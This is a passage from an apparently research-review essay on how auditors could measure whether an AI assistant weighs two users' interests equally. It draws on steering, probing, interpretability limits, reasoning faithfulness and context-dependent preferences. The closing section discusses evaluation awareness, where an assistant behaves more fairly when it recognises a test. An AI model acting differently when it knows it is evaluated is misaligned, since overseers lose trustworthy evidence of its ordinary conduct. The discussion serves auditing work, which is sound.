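*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model played the dictator game, in which one player divides $100 with an anonymous partner who has no say. With a neutral prompt, it gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker, and 22.1% when only that word was changed to "selfish".

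The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 2,048 features that differed strongly between the two personas. They kept only features that differed in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts, which varied the sum of money and used synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They then picked out 328 features that were relatively more active on multi-step reasoning, such as maths problems, and 327 relatively more active on quick judgements about sentiment or stereotypes.

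Next, they ran the model with the generous prompt but patched some features, giving them the values they had under the selfish prompt. Patching the reasoning features cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Patching the quick-judgement features cut it by 1.0 point, and patching an equally large random set of the remaining candidates cut it by 0.6. So the reasoning features had a larger effect than a disturbance of that size would cause by itself. But giving differs by 27 points between the two personas, and the reasoning features alone account for less than two fifths of that gap.

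Zhang and colleagues also made a steering vector from the reasoning and quick-judgement features and used it with the neutral prompt. Generous steering moved the gifts towards half the money, and selfish steering moved them towards nothing. The vector also changed the model's choices in games that were not used to make it. In the trust game, an investor sends money that triples on the way to a partner, who may send some back. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with generous steering and 2.8% with selfish steering. Generous steering also raised contributions to a shared fund and offers in the ultimatum game.

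As a placebo test, the researchers applied the vector to three short puzzles, such as working out the price of a ball from the combined price of a bat and ball. The answers hardly changed, so the vector doesn't alter every number the model produces. But each puzzle has one right answer, and if the model strongly favors that answer, the vector might not change it even if it would change a more open choice.

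These experiments are good evidence that the model uses some of the same features in several kinds of sharing, but weaker evidence that those features make it care more about the other player's benefit. Generous steering also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as the responder in the ultimatum game. A responder who gave more weight to the other player's money should accept lower offers, because a rejection costs both players money. A preference for even splits explains both the larger gifts and the higher demands. The features the researchers linked to fairness also make words like "split", "equal" and "50" more likely, which fits this explanation.

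The researchers tested two more versions of the dictator game that could help separate these explanations. For each dollar given, the partner received 25 cents in one version and four dollars in the other.

| What the model is trying to do | Gift when the partner gets a quarter | Gift when the partner gets four times |
|---|---|---|
| Split the money evenly | $50 | $50 |
| Equalise the two payoffs | $80 | $20 |
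| Maximise the total, with equal weights | $0 | $100 |

Generous steering increased giving in both versions. Under some aggregation rules, a greater weight on the partner could cause this, but so could a pull towards $50. To tell which, an auditor would need to compare the size of the gifts in the two versions, as with the menus that varied the cost of giving.

### Steering towards and away from altruism

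Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made an altruism vector for another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, from altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas. In the dictator game, the model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered towards altruism. Weak steering away from altruism reduced generosity slightly, but stronger steering in that direction made the model offer more in both the dictator and ultimatum games.

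Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions in the activations. Pushing the activations strongly in either direction also made the answers less coherent, so the larger gifts may partly reflect a model that no longer works properly. In either case, an auditor can't assume that pushing one way along a vector increases concern for others and pushing the other way reduces it.

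The researchers also made a vector for how altruistic the model expected other players to be. It changed the model's predictions about others more than the first vector did, so the model seems to represent its own generosity at least partly separately from the generosity it expects of others. This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to change what an assistant believes about a user without changing its concern for that user. However, the experiment tested beliefs about how generous others are, not about what they would gain.

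In both studies, the model kept whatever it didn't give away, as the students did in the giving experiments. An assistant that keeps nothing for itself could be very generous to its users and still count A's benefit double. If steering doubled the weight the assistant gave each user, the users' shares would stay the same.

### Does the model normally use what steers it?

Steering can change a model's behaviour through a route that the model rarely uses on its own. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call a successful steering vector a "control handle" and distinguish it from a variable that the model uses to compute its answer. A vector might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. A probe that reads B's expected gain from the activations shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Patching shows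 that changing certain features is enough to change the output, but not that those features are necessary, because other parts of the network may be able to produce the same result.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on how models work internally and judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. To test whether an assistant needs a representation of B's gain, an auditor could hold that representation fixed while changing the size of B's job in the prompt. If the allocation still changed as usual, the assistant must be getting the information some other way.

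A vector's name can also be misleading. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found directions for care, fairness and other moral concerns in 14 models, and steering along them shifted the models' moral judgements. But the researchers found the fairness direction by comparing scenarios about fairness with other scenarios. It might be just as active when an assistant recognises an unfair division as when it makes a fair one, in which case it would not show how much weight the assistant gives each person.

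### Several explanations of one network

Looking inside a model may not solve the identification problem. The investigator can see every number the model computes, but more than one account of what those numbers do may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search systematically for explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned to report whether exactly one of its two inputs was on.

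Méloux and colleagues looked for parts of this network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85. For each part, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of the logical steps it might be carrying out. Larger networks generally had more explanations, while networks that had learned several tasks had fewer. Language models are much larger but also trained on far more tasks, so it's hard to say how serious the problem is for them. The researchers acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to explain why.

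*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a more general result about matching the steps of a proposed algorithm, such as a weighted sum, to a network's activations. If the match can be as complicated as the investigator likes, then under mild conditions any algorithm can fit any network perfectly. In experiments, the method achieved near-perfect matches even with untrained networks whose parameters were random. An investigator with that much freedom could find both equal weights and 2:1 weights in the same assistant. Hu and Chen's formula for welfare weights has the same weakness.

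Requiring a simple match, such as a straight line in the activations, makes this harder, but the investigator must then assume that the model stores benefits that way. Even a simple vector may not be unique. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out that if the later layers ignore some direction, adding it to a steering vector doesn't change the output. They used two methods to make vectors for five traits, such as politeness. In one case, the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions but had almost the same measured effects. This is less surprising if neither vector had much effect, so the comparison is most informative for traits that steering changes a lot.

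Some of this ambiguity is acceptable in an audit. An auditor can use either of two vectors if both raise the assistant's estimate of B's gain and affect the allocation equally. But the choice matters a great deal if one vector changes the estimate and the other changes the weight.

### A proposed test

To learn the weights, an investigator would have to change the benefit the model expects for each principal and compare the effects on its choice. A limited search in October 2026 found no experiment that has done this. As a proposal, it could work as follows:

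1. Write many cases in which A and B both want the computer for the night, varying how many hours of work it would save each of them.
2. Train probes to read A's gain and B's gain from the activations, and check them on new jobs, names and wordings.
3. Use the probes to make a small push that raises A's represented gain by one hour. Check that the model's separate forecast for A rises by an hour while its forecast for B stays the same.
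4. Measure how much the push changes the model's choice, then do the same for B. Repeat everything with the users' roles and order swapped, and with random pushes of the same size.

Suppose the assistant compares the two weighted benefits and chooses with some noise, so that

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{w_A\,g_A - w_B\,g_B}{s}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gains the model represents and $s$ is the choice noise. The left side is the log odds of choosing A. An extra hour for A raises it by $w_A/s$, and an extra hour for B lowers it by $w_B/s$.

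If these effects are 0.6 and 0.3, the push for A raises a 50% chance of choosing A to about 65%, and the push for B lowers the same 50% chance to about 43%. Dividing the first effect by the second cancels out the noise and suggests that A has twice B's weight. Because the push changes the represented gains directly, the auditor doesn't have to rely on the assistant believing figures in the prompt.

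The 2:1 result depends on the formula. The choice model used earlier to calculate sample sizes compares the ratio of weighted gains instead of the difference. Suppose an assistant that follows this model has equal weights and a noise of 0.3, and expects A to gain 5 hours and B to gain 10. An extra hour is a 20% increase for A but a 10% increase for B, so the effects are about 0.61 and 0.32. The auditor would see almost the same numbers as before and wrongly conclude that the assistant favours A.

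To avoid this mistake, the auditor should start both users at the same gain and then repeat the test at other levels. If the effects stay constant, the weighted difference is a reasonable description. If they shrink in proportion as the gains grow, the assistant is probably comparing ratios. The auditor then can't infer anything about the weights from the sizes of the effects and has to look for the switch point instead.

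### The scale problem inside the model

"The same amount" also needs a definition. As Venkatesh and Kurapath note, the length of a push has no natural meaning, because doubling a steering vector and halving its strength produces the same result. Suppose a push of length 1 is equivalent to two extra hours for A but one for B. The effects of 0.6 and 0.3 are then both 0.3 per hour, so the weights are equal.

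The proposed test avoids this problem by measuring each push in hours saved. It can then show only whether the assistant gives each hour equal weight, not whether hours are the right scale for comparing two people's interests.

The activations may also leave it unclear what the assistant is weighing. Suppose the auditor finds that the model stores each hour saved as 2 for A and as 1 for B. The 2 might be an estimate that an hour does A twice as much good, or it might already include a weight of 2 on A's benefit. Allocations are ambiguous for the same reason, because they depend on the product of weight and benefit. Asking the model to forecast each user's well-being might help, if it used the same stored numbers to answer.

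*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes how log odds at first change roughly in proportion to the size of a push, but no longer do so when the push is large. The auditor should therefore try pushes of several sizes in both directions and compare A and B only where the effects are still proportional.

A trained network may also have no single stored weight for each person. It might favour A because it tends to serve the first-named user, associates A's job title with urgency and has learned to put subscribers first. Each tendency would affect only some requests. Effects of 0.6 and 0.3 would then accurately summarise its choices in the tested cases, even if no part of the network multiplied A's benefit by 2.

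The test could still be useful if it showed no effect. An assistant that always splits a divisible resource evenly might represent both users' gains accurately but ignore them. Raising or lowering either represented gain would then leave the hours split 6–6, whereas an assistant with equal concern should usually change the split when one user's gain changes enough.

### The closest experiments so far

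Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, carried out a similar intervention on a model's preferences between tasks. They offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which it chose, and trained a probe to predict these preferences from its activations. Then they added the resulting vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Going from the strongest push against a task to the strongest push in its favour raised the chance that the model chose it from about 1% to about 99%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

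The experiment shows that an investigator can change a model's valuation of one option in a pair, as the proposed test would require. It also shows two difficulties. The probe predicted best at layer 32, but steering worked best around layer 23, so the best layer for reading a preference may not be the best one for changing it. And when both tasks were harmless, lowering the model's valuation of one could completely decide the choice, but raising it had only a small effect. The researchers suspect that the model already valued most of these tasks highly. If its valuation of B's gain were already near the maximum, an equal upward push would have less effect for B than for A, whatever weight the model gave each person.

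Gilg and colleagues' vector also represents how much the model favours an option overall. A similar vector for "give the computer to A" would probably combine how much A benefits with how much weight the model gives A. The auditor would therefore need to intervene at an earlier stage, where the model represents only the benefit.

Models may not keep the benefit attached to the right person. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models describe two meaningless "zones" and steered the models towards positive or negative states while they processed the text about one zone. The steering affected which zone the models later chose. The effect was about as large when the text described somebody else's visit, so the models seem to have stored the good or bad state as a property of the zone and not of the visitor. In the computing case, steering meant to raise A's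 benefit might make the option look better to the model regardless of who benefits. The proposed test includes separate forecasts to detect this.

Most other work on steering in economic games is about how a model plays against others. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), for example, compares sparse autoencoders, probes and prompts using the ultimatum game and a lottery.

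### Written reasoning

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read this much more easily than activations. Suppose an assistant writes that A and B matter equally, that A's job is due tomorrow, and that A should therefore get 8 of the 12 hours. The auditor needs to know whether the deadline led to the larger share.

Written reasoning can affect what a model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-choice action was correct. When the model had assigned a probability below 70% to the action it would eventually take, the added sentence always changed its leading choice. When the probability was at least 95%, the sentence still changed that choice 62.5% of the time. But saying that another action is correct works almost like an instruction,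 so this is better evidence that models respond to text in their reasoning than that they act on the reasons they give.

Reasoning can also change while the choice stays the same. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models bid in auctions. A prompt telling them to consider the worst case for each bid raised the share of responses with worst-case language from 2% to 43%, but the average error in their bids fell only from $3.24 to $3.07. Claude and Gemma models bid better with the prompt, while Gemini and GPT-4o bid worse. Even so, an auditor who read only the reasoning would have expected a much clearer improvement.

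Sun and Zhang found a similar gap in a game where the model had caused another player to lose $100 and could offer compensation. When they steered the model strongly towards altruism, the altruism ratings that a second model gave its responses tripled, but the compensation offered rose by only 50%. An assistant could likewise become much better at expressing concern for B without giving B many more hours.

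The choice can also change while the text stays the same. In one of Berg and Kaiser's experiments, the models first wrote about both zones without steering. The researchers then had them reprocess the same text with steering applied only to the parts about one zone, and switched it off before the choice. The steering still influenced which zone most of the seven models preferred. Someone reading the full transcript could not have seen the cause. The researchers created this cause artificially, so the experiment shows that hidden influences are possible but not how common they are.

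An auditor can test a stated reason by editing it. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that A's job is due tomorrow, the auditor can change the name to B, let the assistant continue from there and see whether the larger share moves to B. The auditor should also look for influences the reasoning omits. For example, if A's share grows whenever A pays for the subscription, but the assistant never mentions payment, its reasoning is incomplete. Both tests can show whether the reasoning is worth using as evidence, but neither measures how much weight the assistant gives each person.

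### Asking the model about its weights

The auditor could ask the assistant how many hours saved for B it considers as important as one hour saved for A. The assistant might answer "one" because it accurately knows how it makes decisions, but almost any assistant trained to be polite and fair would give the same answer. Berg and Kaiser raise the same problem for questions about a model's feelings, where genuine introspection, imitation and a rehearsed answer can all produce the same words.

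Some research suggests that models' self-reports can be informative. Berg and Kaiser cite a 2025 study in which Plunkett and colleagues found that models could report quantitative features of decision processes they had been trained on, and that further training improved the reports. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Lindsey in which researchers inserted concepts directly into a model's activations. The model could sometimes detect and identify the concepts, but not reliably.

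These findings suggest a way to check an assistant's reports. The auditor could train several copies of the model to divide time using known weights, such as 1:1, 2:1 and 1:3, without stating the weights in words. If the copies reported the right ratios for new users and new tasks, the auditor could put more confidence in a report from the original assistant. If they all claimed to treat everyone equally, the original's claim to do so would be very weak evidence that it does.

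Even accurate copies wouldn't settle the question, because the original may not have a fixed ratio to report. The auditor should therefore compare the assistant's answer with its switch points. If the assistant says that an hour for A and an hour for B matter equally, but keeps choosing A until B stands to gain twice as many hours, its answer doesn't describe its choices in those cases. Even if the answer and the switch points agree, the assistant may behave differently when it doesn't recognise the situation as a test.

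## Do weights measured in tests hold in other situations?

Suppose an auditor finds that an assistant gives A and B equal weight when asked directly how to divide computer time. Later, the same assistant is editing a newsletter for A and B and has room for only one of their announcements. The audit is evidence about this decision only if the weights carry over from one task to the other.

### The same question inside a different task

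Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models' preferences hold across situations. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama, to choose between pairs of options, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. Sometimes the question stood alone, and sometimes the model had to answer it while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In those cases, a line before the question named the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task before choosing. The options stayed the same, and the model was never told to play a different character.

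About half the choices compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The rest compared 50 outcomes, such as a nuclear war, preventing a death in South Asia, receiving $10,000 or saving 100 dogs. The researchers estimated a utility for each outcome in each context, using the same kind of statistical model as Mazeika and colleagues.

The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The average correlation between rankings from two contexts was 0.96, partly because every model puts nuclear war near the bottom whatever it is writing. Finer comparisons were much less stable. About 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and those about human lives in different regions were among the least stable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from modifying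 itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

To compare these shifts with ordinary noise, the researchers repeated the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded instructions and with different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Changing the task significantly changed the model's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the instructions did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%), about the rate expected by chance.

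The shifts also had a consistent direction, as all five models leaned further towards the Global South in the video script than they did on average. On the subjective traits, Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries of the Global South an average of 2.7 places below those of the Global North when the question stood alone, but only 0.7 places below in the video script. Rewording changed this gap by at most a third of a place.

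### How far the exchange rates moved

Trhlik and colleagues calculated an exchange rate for each pair of outcomes by dividing one utility by the other. For the median pair, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. The individual models' medians ranged from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

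The size of this shift is less certain than its existence, partly because the ratios depend on where zero is. The researchers set zero at "no change from the current state". Suppose outcomes X and Y have utilities of 2 and 1 when the model writes a news article, a ratio of 2. If the model dislikes the status quo more when it writes a Reddit post, both utilities might rise by 1, to 3 and 2. The ratio then falls to 1.5, although the gap between X and Y stays the same. The researchers did find that one model, Mistral Small 4, strongly disliked the status quo in the Reddit context.

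Comparing the largest and smallest of five estimates also exaggerates the differences between contexts, because some of the spread comes from estimation error. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55, compared with 2.47 for the most extreme two of the five. Error alone could produce a factor of 2.47 only if each estimate were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, which seems a lot for the median pair after so many choices. But the checks on rewording and temperature covered only the country rankings, so there is no direct measure of how much the exchange rates would have varied without a change of context.

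The factor also depended on how the models answered. Qwen3-30B's median shift was only 1.36 when it had to choose immediately instead of reasoning first. Reasoning also reportedly brought exchange rates between nationalities closer to 1. It may therefore make a model's answers more even-handed in one context but more variable across several.

Most of the pairs did not compare people with people, so none of these factors applies directly to A and B. But if the weights between users changed by even a factor of 1.55, an assistant could pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1.1 in one task and give A about 1.5 times as much weight as B in the next.

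### No fixed weights, or a poor measurement?

One explanation is that the model has no single set of weights. It learned from news reports, school essays and Reddit posts by people with different values, and each task may bring out a different set. Trhlik and colleagues favour a similar view, that a model has a family of preferences that depend on context.

The model may instead have stable weights that the questions measure badly. When it writes a Reddit post, it might choose the option that a typical poster would choose, just as a speechwriter can argue for a policy without supporting it. The researchers leave open whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects.

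An auditor could separate these explanations by giving the assistant a real decision inside each writing task. While drafting the article or the post, the assistant would also have to divide computer time between A and B, with the same stated gains every time. The auditor would then compare the switch point for the hours with the exchange rate in the assistant's answers to questions.

| Across the writing tasks, the exchange rate in the answers changes and the switch point for real hours | What this would suggest |
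|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stable weights that the questions measure badly |
| Changes in step with the answers | Weights that depend on the context |
| Changes, but not in step with the answers | Weights that depend on the context and questions that don't measure them |

Two experiments from 2026 come close to this comparison. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first estimated seven models' utilities for outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The estimates predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

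Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could write better than they did without one. Entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% against entries with no cause attached. The quality of the writing therefore changed with some consequences, but it didn't follow the models' own rankings. Those rankings could still affect allocations, because a model might save the people it ranks highest when given the choice, even if it doesn't write a better essay to get that choice. But an assistant also divides its effort among users, and an auditor can't assume that preferences measured with paired questions predict who gets more of it.

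*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 standard tests of preferences with language models' behaviour in three games. In each game, what was best for one player could harm the group or the environment. The tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but preferences estimated from one game helped predict choices in the others.

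The method estimates the model's mistakes along with its preferences. For example, a player who thinks only one round ahead may use up a shared resource without being indifferent to the others who need it. Similarly, an assistant could neglect B because it failed to foresee that a delay tonight would make B miss a deadline next week.

The result supports the view that models have stable preferences that simple questions don't detect. But Abels and colleagues told the models what to value, using 24 profiles. Some of the consistency between games may therefore come from the models following the same instructions, and an assistant without such instructions might be less consistent.

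### Predicting behaviour under new conditions

Prediction is harder when conditions change, for example from a mild shortage of computer time to a severe one, than when only the writing task changes and A's and B's needs stay the same. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an agent's past behaviour can show about its choices in unobserved conditions. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to score best, and that it has learned the true effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it. The observer sees the agent's circumstances, decisions and scores, but not its beliefs about cause and effect.

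In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, X and Y. A new drug would move every patient into a blood-pressure group that already includes 40% of them. The records show how well each treatment works for that 40%, but not how the other 60% would respond if the drug moved them into the group. One set of beliefs that fits the records perfectly gives X an 80% success rate under the new drug and Y 20%. Another set fits just as well and gives X 40% and Y 80%. The system would choose X with the first set and Y with the second, and collecting more of the same records could not show which set the system holds.

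The records do set some limits. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the new condition already held in a share $p$ of the observed cases, whichever option the agent took. If $m_X$ and $m_Y$ are the average scores of the two options in those cases, the advantage that the agent expects X to have over Y under the new condition must lie between

$$p\,(m_X - m_Y) - (1-p) \quad \text{and} \quad p\,(m_X - m_Y) + (1-p)$$

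This is the simplest case of the paper's first theorem. An observer can rule out Y only if the lower limit of X's expected advantage is above zero. In the medical example, $p$ is 0.4, $m_X$ is 1 and $m_Y$ is 0.5, so that advantage could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

Suppose severe shortages occurred on 5% of the nights in an audit, and on those nights one way of dividing the hours scored 0.5 more than another. The limits are about −0.93 and 0.98, so the auditor can't say which division the assistant would choose if every night had a severe shortage. If they had occurred on 70% of the nights, the limits would be 0.05 and 0.65, and the auditor could rule out the worse division. If they had never occurred, the limits would be −1 and 1, and the auditor would have no information about which division the assistant would choose.

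The limits are this wide because the nights with severe shortages may have been unusual in other ways. Perhaps they all came just before a deadline, when the jobs were different too. An auditor who creates shortages on randomly chosen nights removes this doubt and can rely on the results from those nights. Bellot and colleagues show that, in general, data from several environments narrow the limits. They also show that the observer can't rule out any choice if the agent knows conditions will change but neither of them knows how.

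These results assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, which is what an auditor of equal concern is trying to find out. The paper considers an agent whose goal is different from but related to the one the observer can measure. The limits are then wider, and without an assumption about how closely the two goals are related, the observer cannot rule out any choice.

An auditor who has tested an assistant only under mild scarcity is in that position. Suppose one assistant always gives A and B equal weight, while another does so when both jobs will finish on time but triples A's weight when A's job might fail completely. If every test had between 8 and 12 hours available and both jobs always finished on time, the two assistants would have made identical choices. Now suppose that only 3 hours are available one night and A's job might fail completely. With the logarithmic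 benefits from earlier and equal benefit factors, the first assistant would give each user 1.5 hours, while the second would give A 2.25 hours and B 45 minutes.

Bellot and colleagues also study a fairness gap, which they define as the change in outcome that the agent believes would follow if a person had belonged to a different group while the agent's decision stayed the same. Their theorem implies that if people in the original group score 0.7 on average, the gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3, whatever the agent does. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are nearly fair. Identity swaps still test whether the decision itself changes with the person's identity, but passing one reveals little about what the assistant believes its decisions do to people in different groups.

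### Weights that change for a reason

A change in the weights may be something the principals want, rather than a fault or a measurement error. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that two principals with different beliefs may both want their agent's priorities to change over time. They look for a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem leads to fixed weights when the principals share beliefs, but when their beliefs differ, fixed weights can leave both expecting less than they would under another policy.

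In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake entirely to Alice and a green cake entirely to Bob, each expects 90% of 30, or 27. Because they disagree about the colour, both prefer this to an even split, which would give them 20 each.

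Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must do something like this in general. It judges what each action would do for a principal by that principal's own beliefs, and it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had given to what the agent has since observed:

$$\frac{w_A^{\text{new}}}{w_B^{\text{new}}} = \frac{w_A}{w_B} \cdot \frac{P_A(\text{event})}{P_B(\text{event})}$$

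Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives some event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.4. The ratio of their weights becomes 0.8 to 0.4, or 2:1, if the event happens, and 0.2 to 0.6, or 1:3, if it doesn't. With logarithmic benefits and equal benefit factors, the assistant divides the 12 hours in proportion to the weights, so A and B get 8 and 4 hours if the event happens and 3 and 9 if it doesn't. A expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 hours, and B expects 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7 hours. Each also expects more benefit than they would get from a guaranteed 6 hours.

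Whether this is still equal concern depends on whether we judge it before or after the event. Before the event, the assistant gives both users the same weight, and the rule for changing the weights doesn't depend on who they are. If A and B had held each other's beliefs, they would also have received each other's shares, so the rule is swap invariant. After the event, a benefit to B counts half as much as the same benefit to A, so the later decision, considered alone, fails the definition of equal concern.

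There is a good case for judging the arrangement as a whole, at least when both users have agreed to it. People who lose a fair bet can't usually complain that the person holding the stakes cares less about them. Critch and Russell assume this kind of agreement. Their principals choose the policy together, each knowing what the other believes and still disagreeing with it.

The case is much weaker if the assistant adopts the rule without asking. Both users expect 7 hours, but there are only 12 to share, so at least one of them must be mistaken about the odds. B may forecast worse only because A has better information, and the rule would then give less computer time to the person who already knows less. The losses can also accumulate. After ten events that A gave a probability of 0.8 and B gave 0.4, the ratio would be 1,024 to 1, and B would get about 42 seconds of the 12 hours. Pareto optimality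 also doesn't require the starting weights to be fair, since the theorem allows any weights, including 100 to 1.

An auditor who tests this assistant after the event will measure weights of 2:1 and may take them for ordinary favouritism. To tell favouritism from Critch and Russell's rule, the auditor needs the history of what each user predicted and agreed to. The auditor could also give the assistant the same case with the two users' forecasts exchanged. If the assistant follows the rule, the larger share should move to B.

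### When the assistant recognises a test

An assistant may also behave differently because it recognises that somebody is testing it, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This could happen without any intention to deceive if training taught the assistant to associate prompts that resemble fairness tests with equal shares.

Even a moderate chance that an assistant recognises a test and acts more fairly during it makes a pass much less informative. Suppose a fair assistant passes a test 90% of the time. A biased assistant passes 10% of the time if it treats the case as ordinary work, but 90% of the time if it recognises the test. If it never recognises the test, a pass is 9 times as likely from the fair assistant. If it recognises half of the tests, it passes 50% of the time, and a pass is only 1.8 times as likely from the fair one. A failure remains better evidence, because the biased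 assistant still fails 5 times as often as the fair one.

The format of a test may affect the weights it measures. In the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, the bare question looked most like a test, and it produced the second most unusual rankings of outcomes, after the Reddit post. The researchers did not measure whether the models recognised a test, and the difference may come only from the style of writing that a bare question invites. An auditor can check for the effect more directly by putting the same conflict between A and B in an obvious test and in a realistic stretch of work, with the same gains and the same amount of reasoning. If the hours are equal only in the obvious test, the result shouldn't count as evidence about the assistant's ordinary work.
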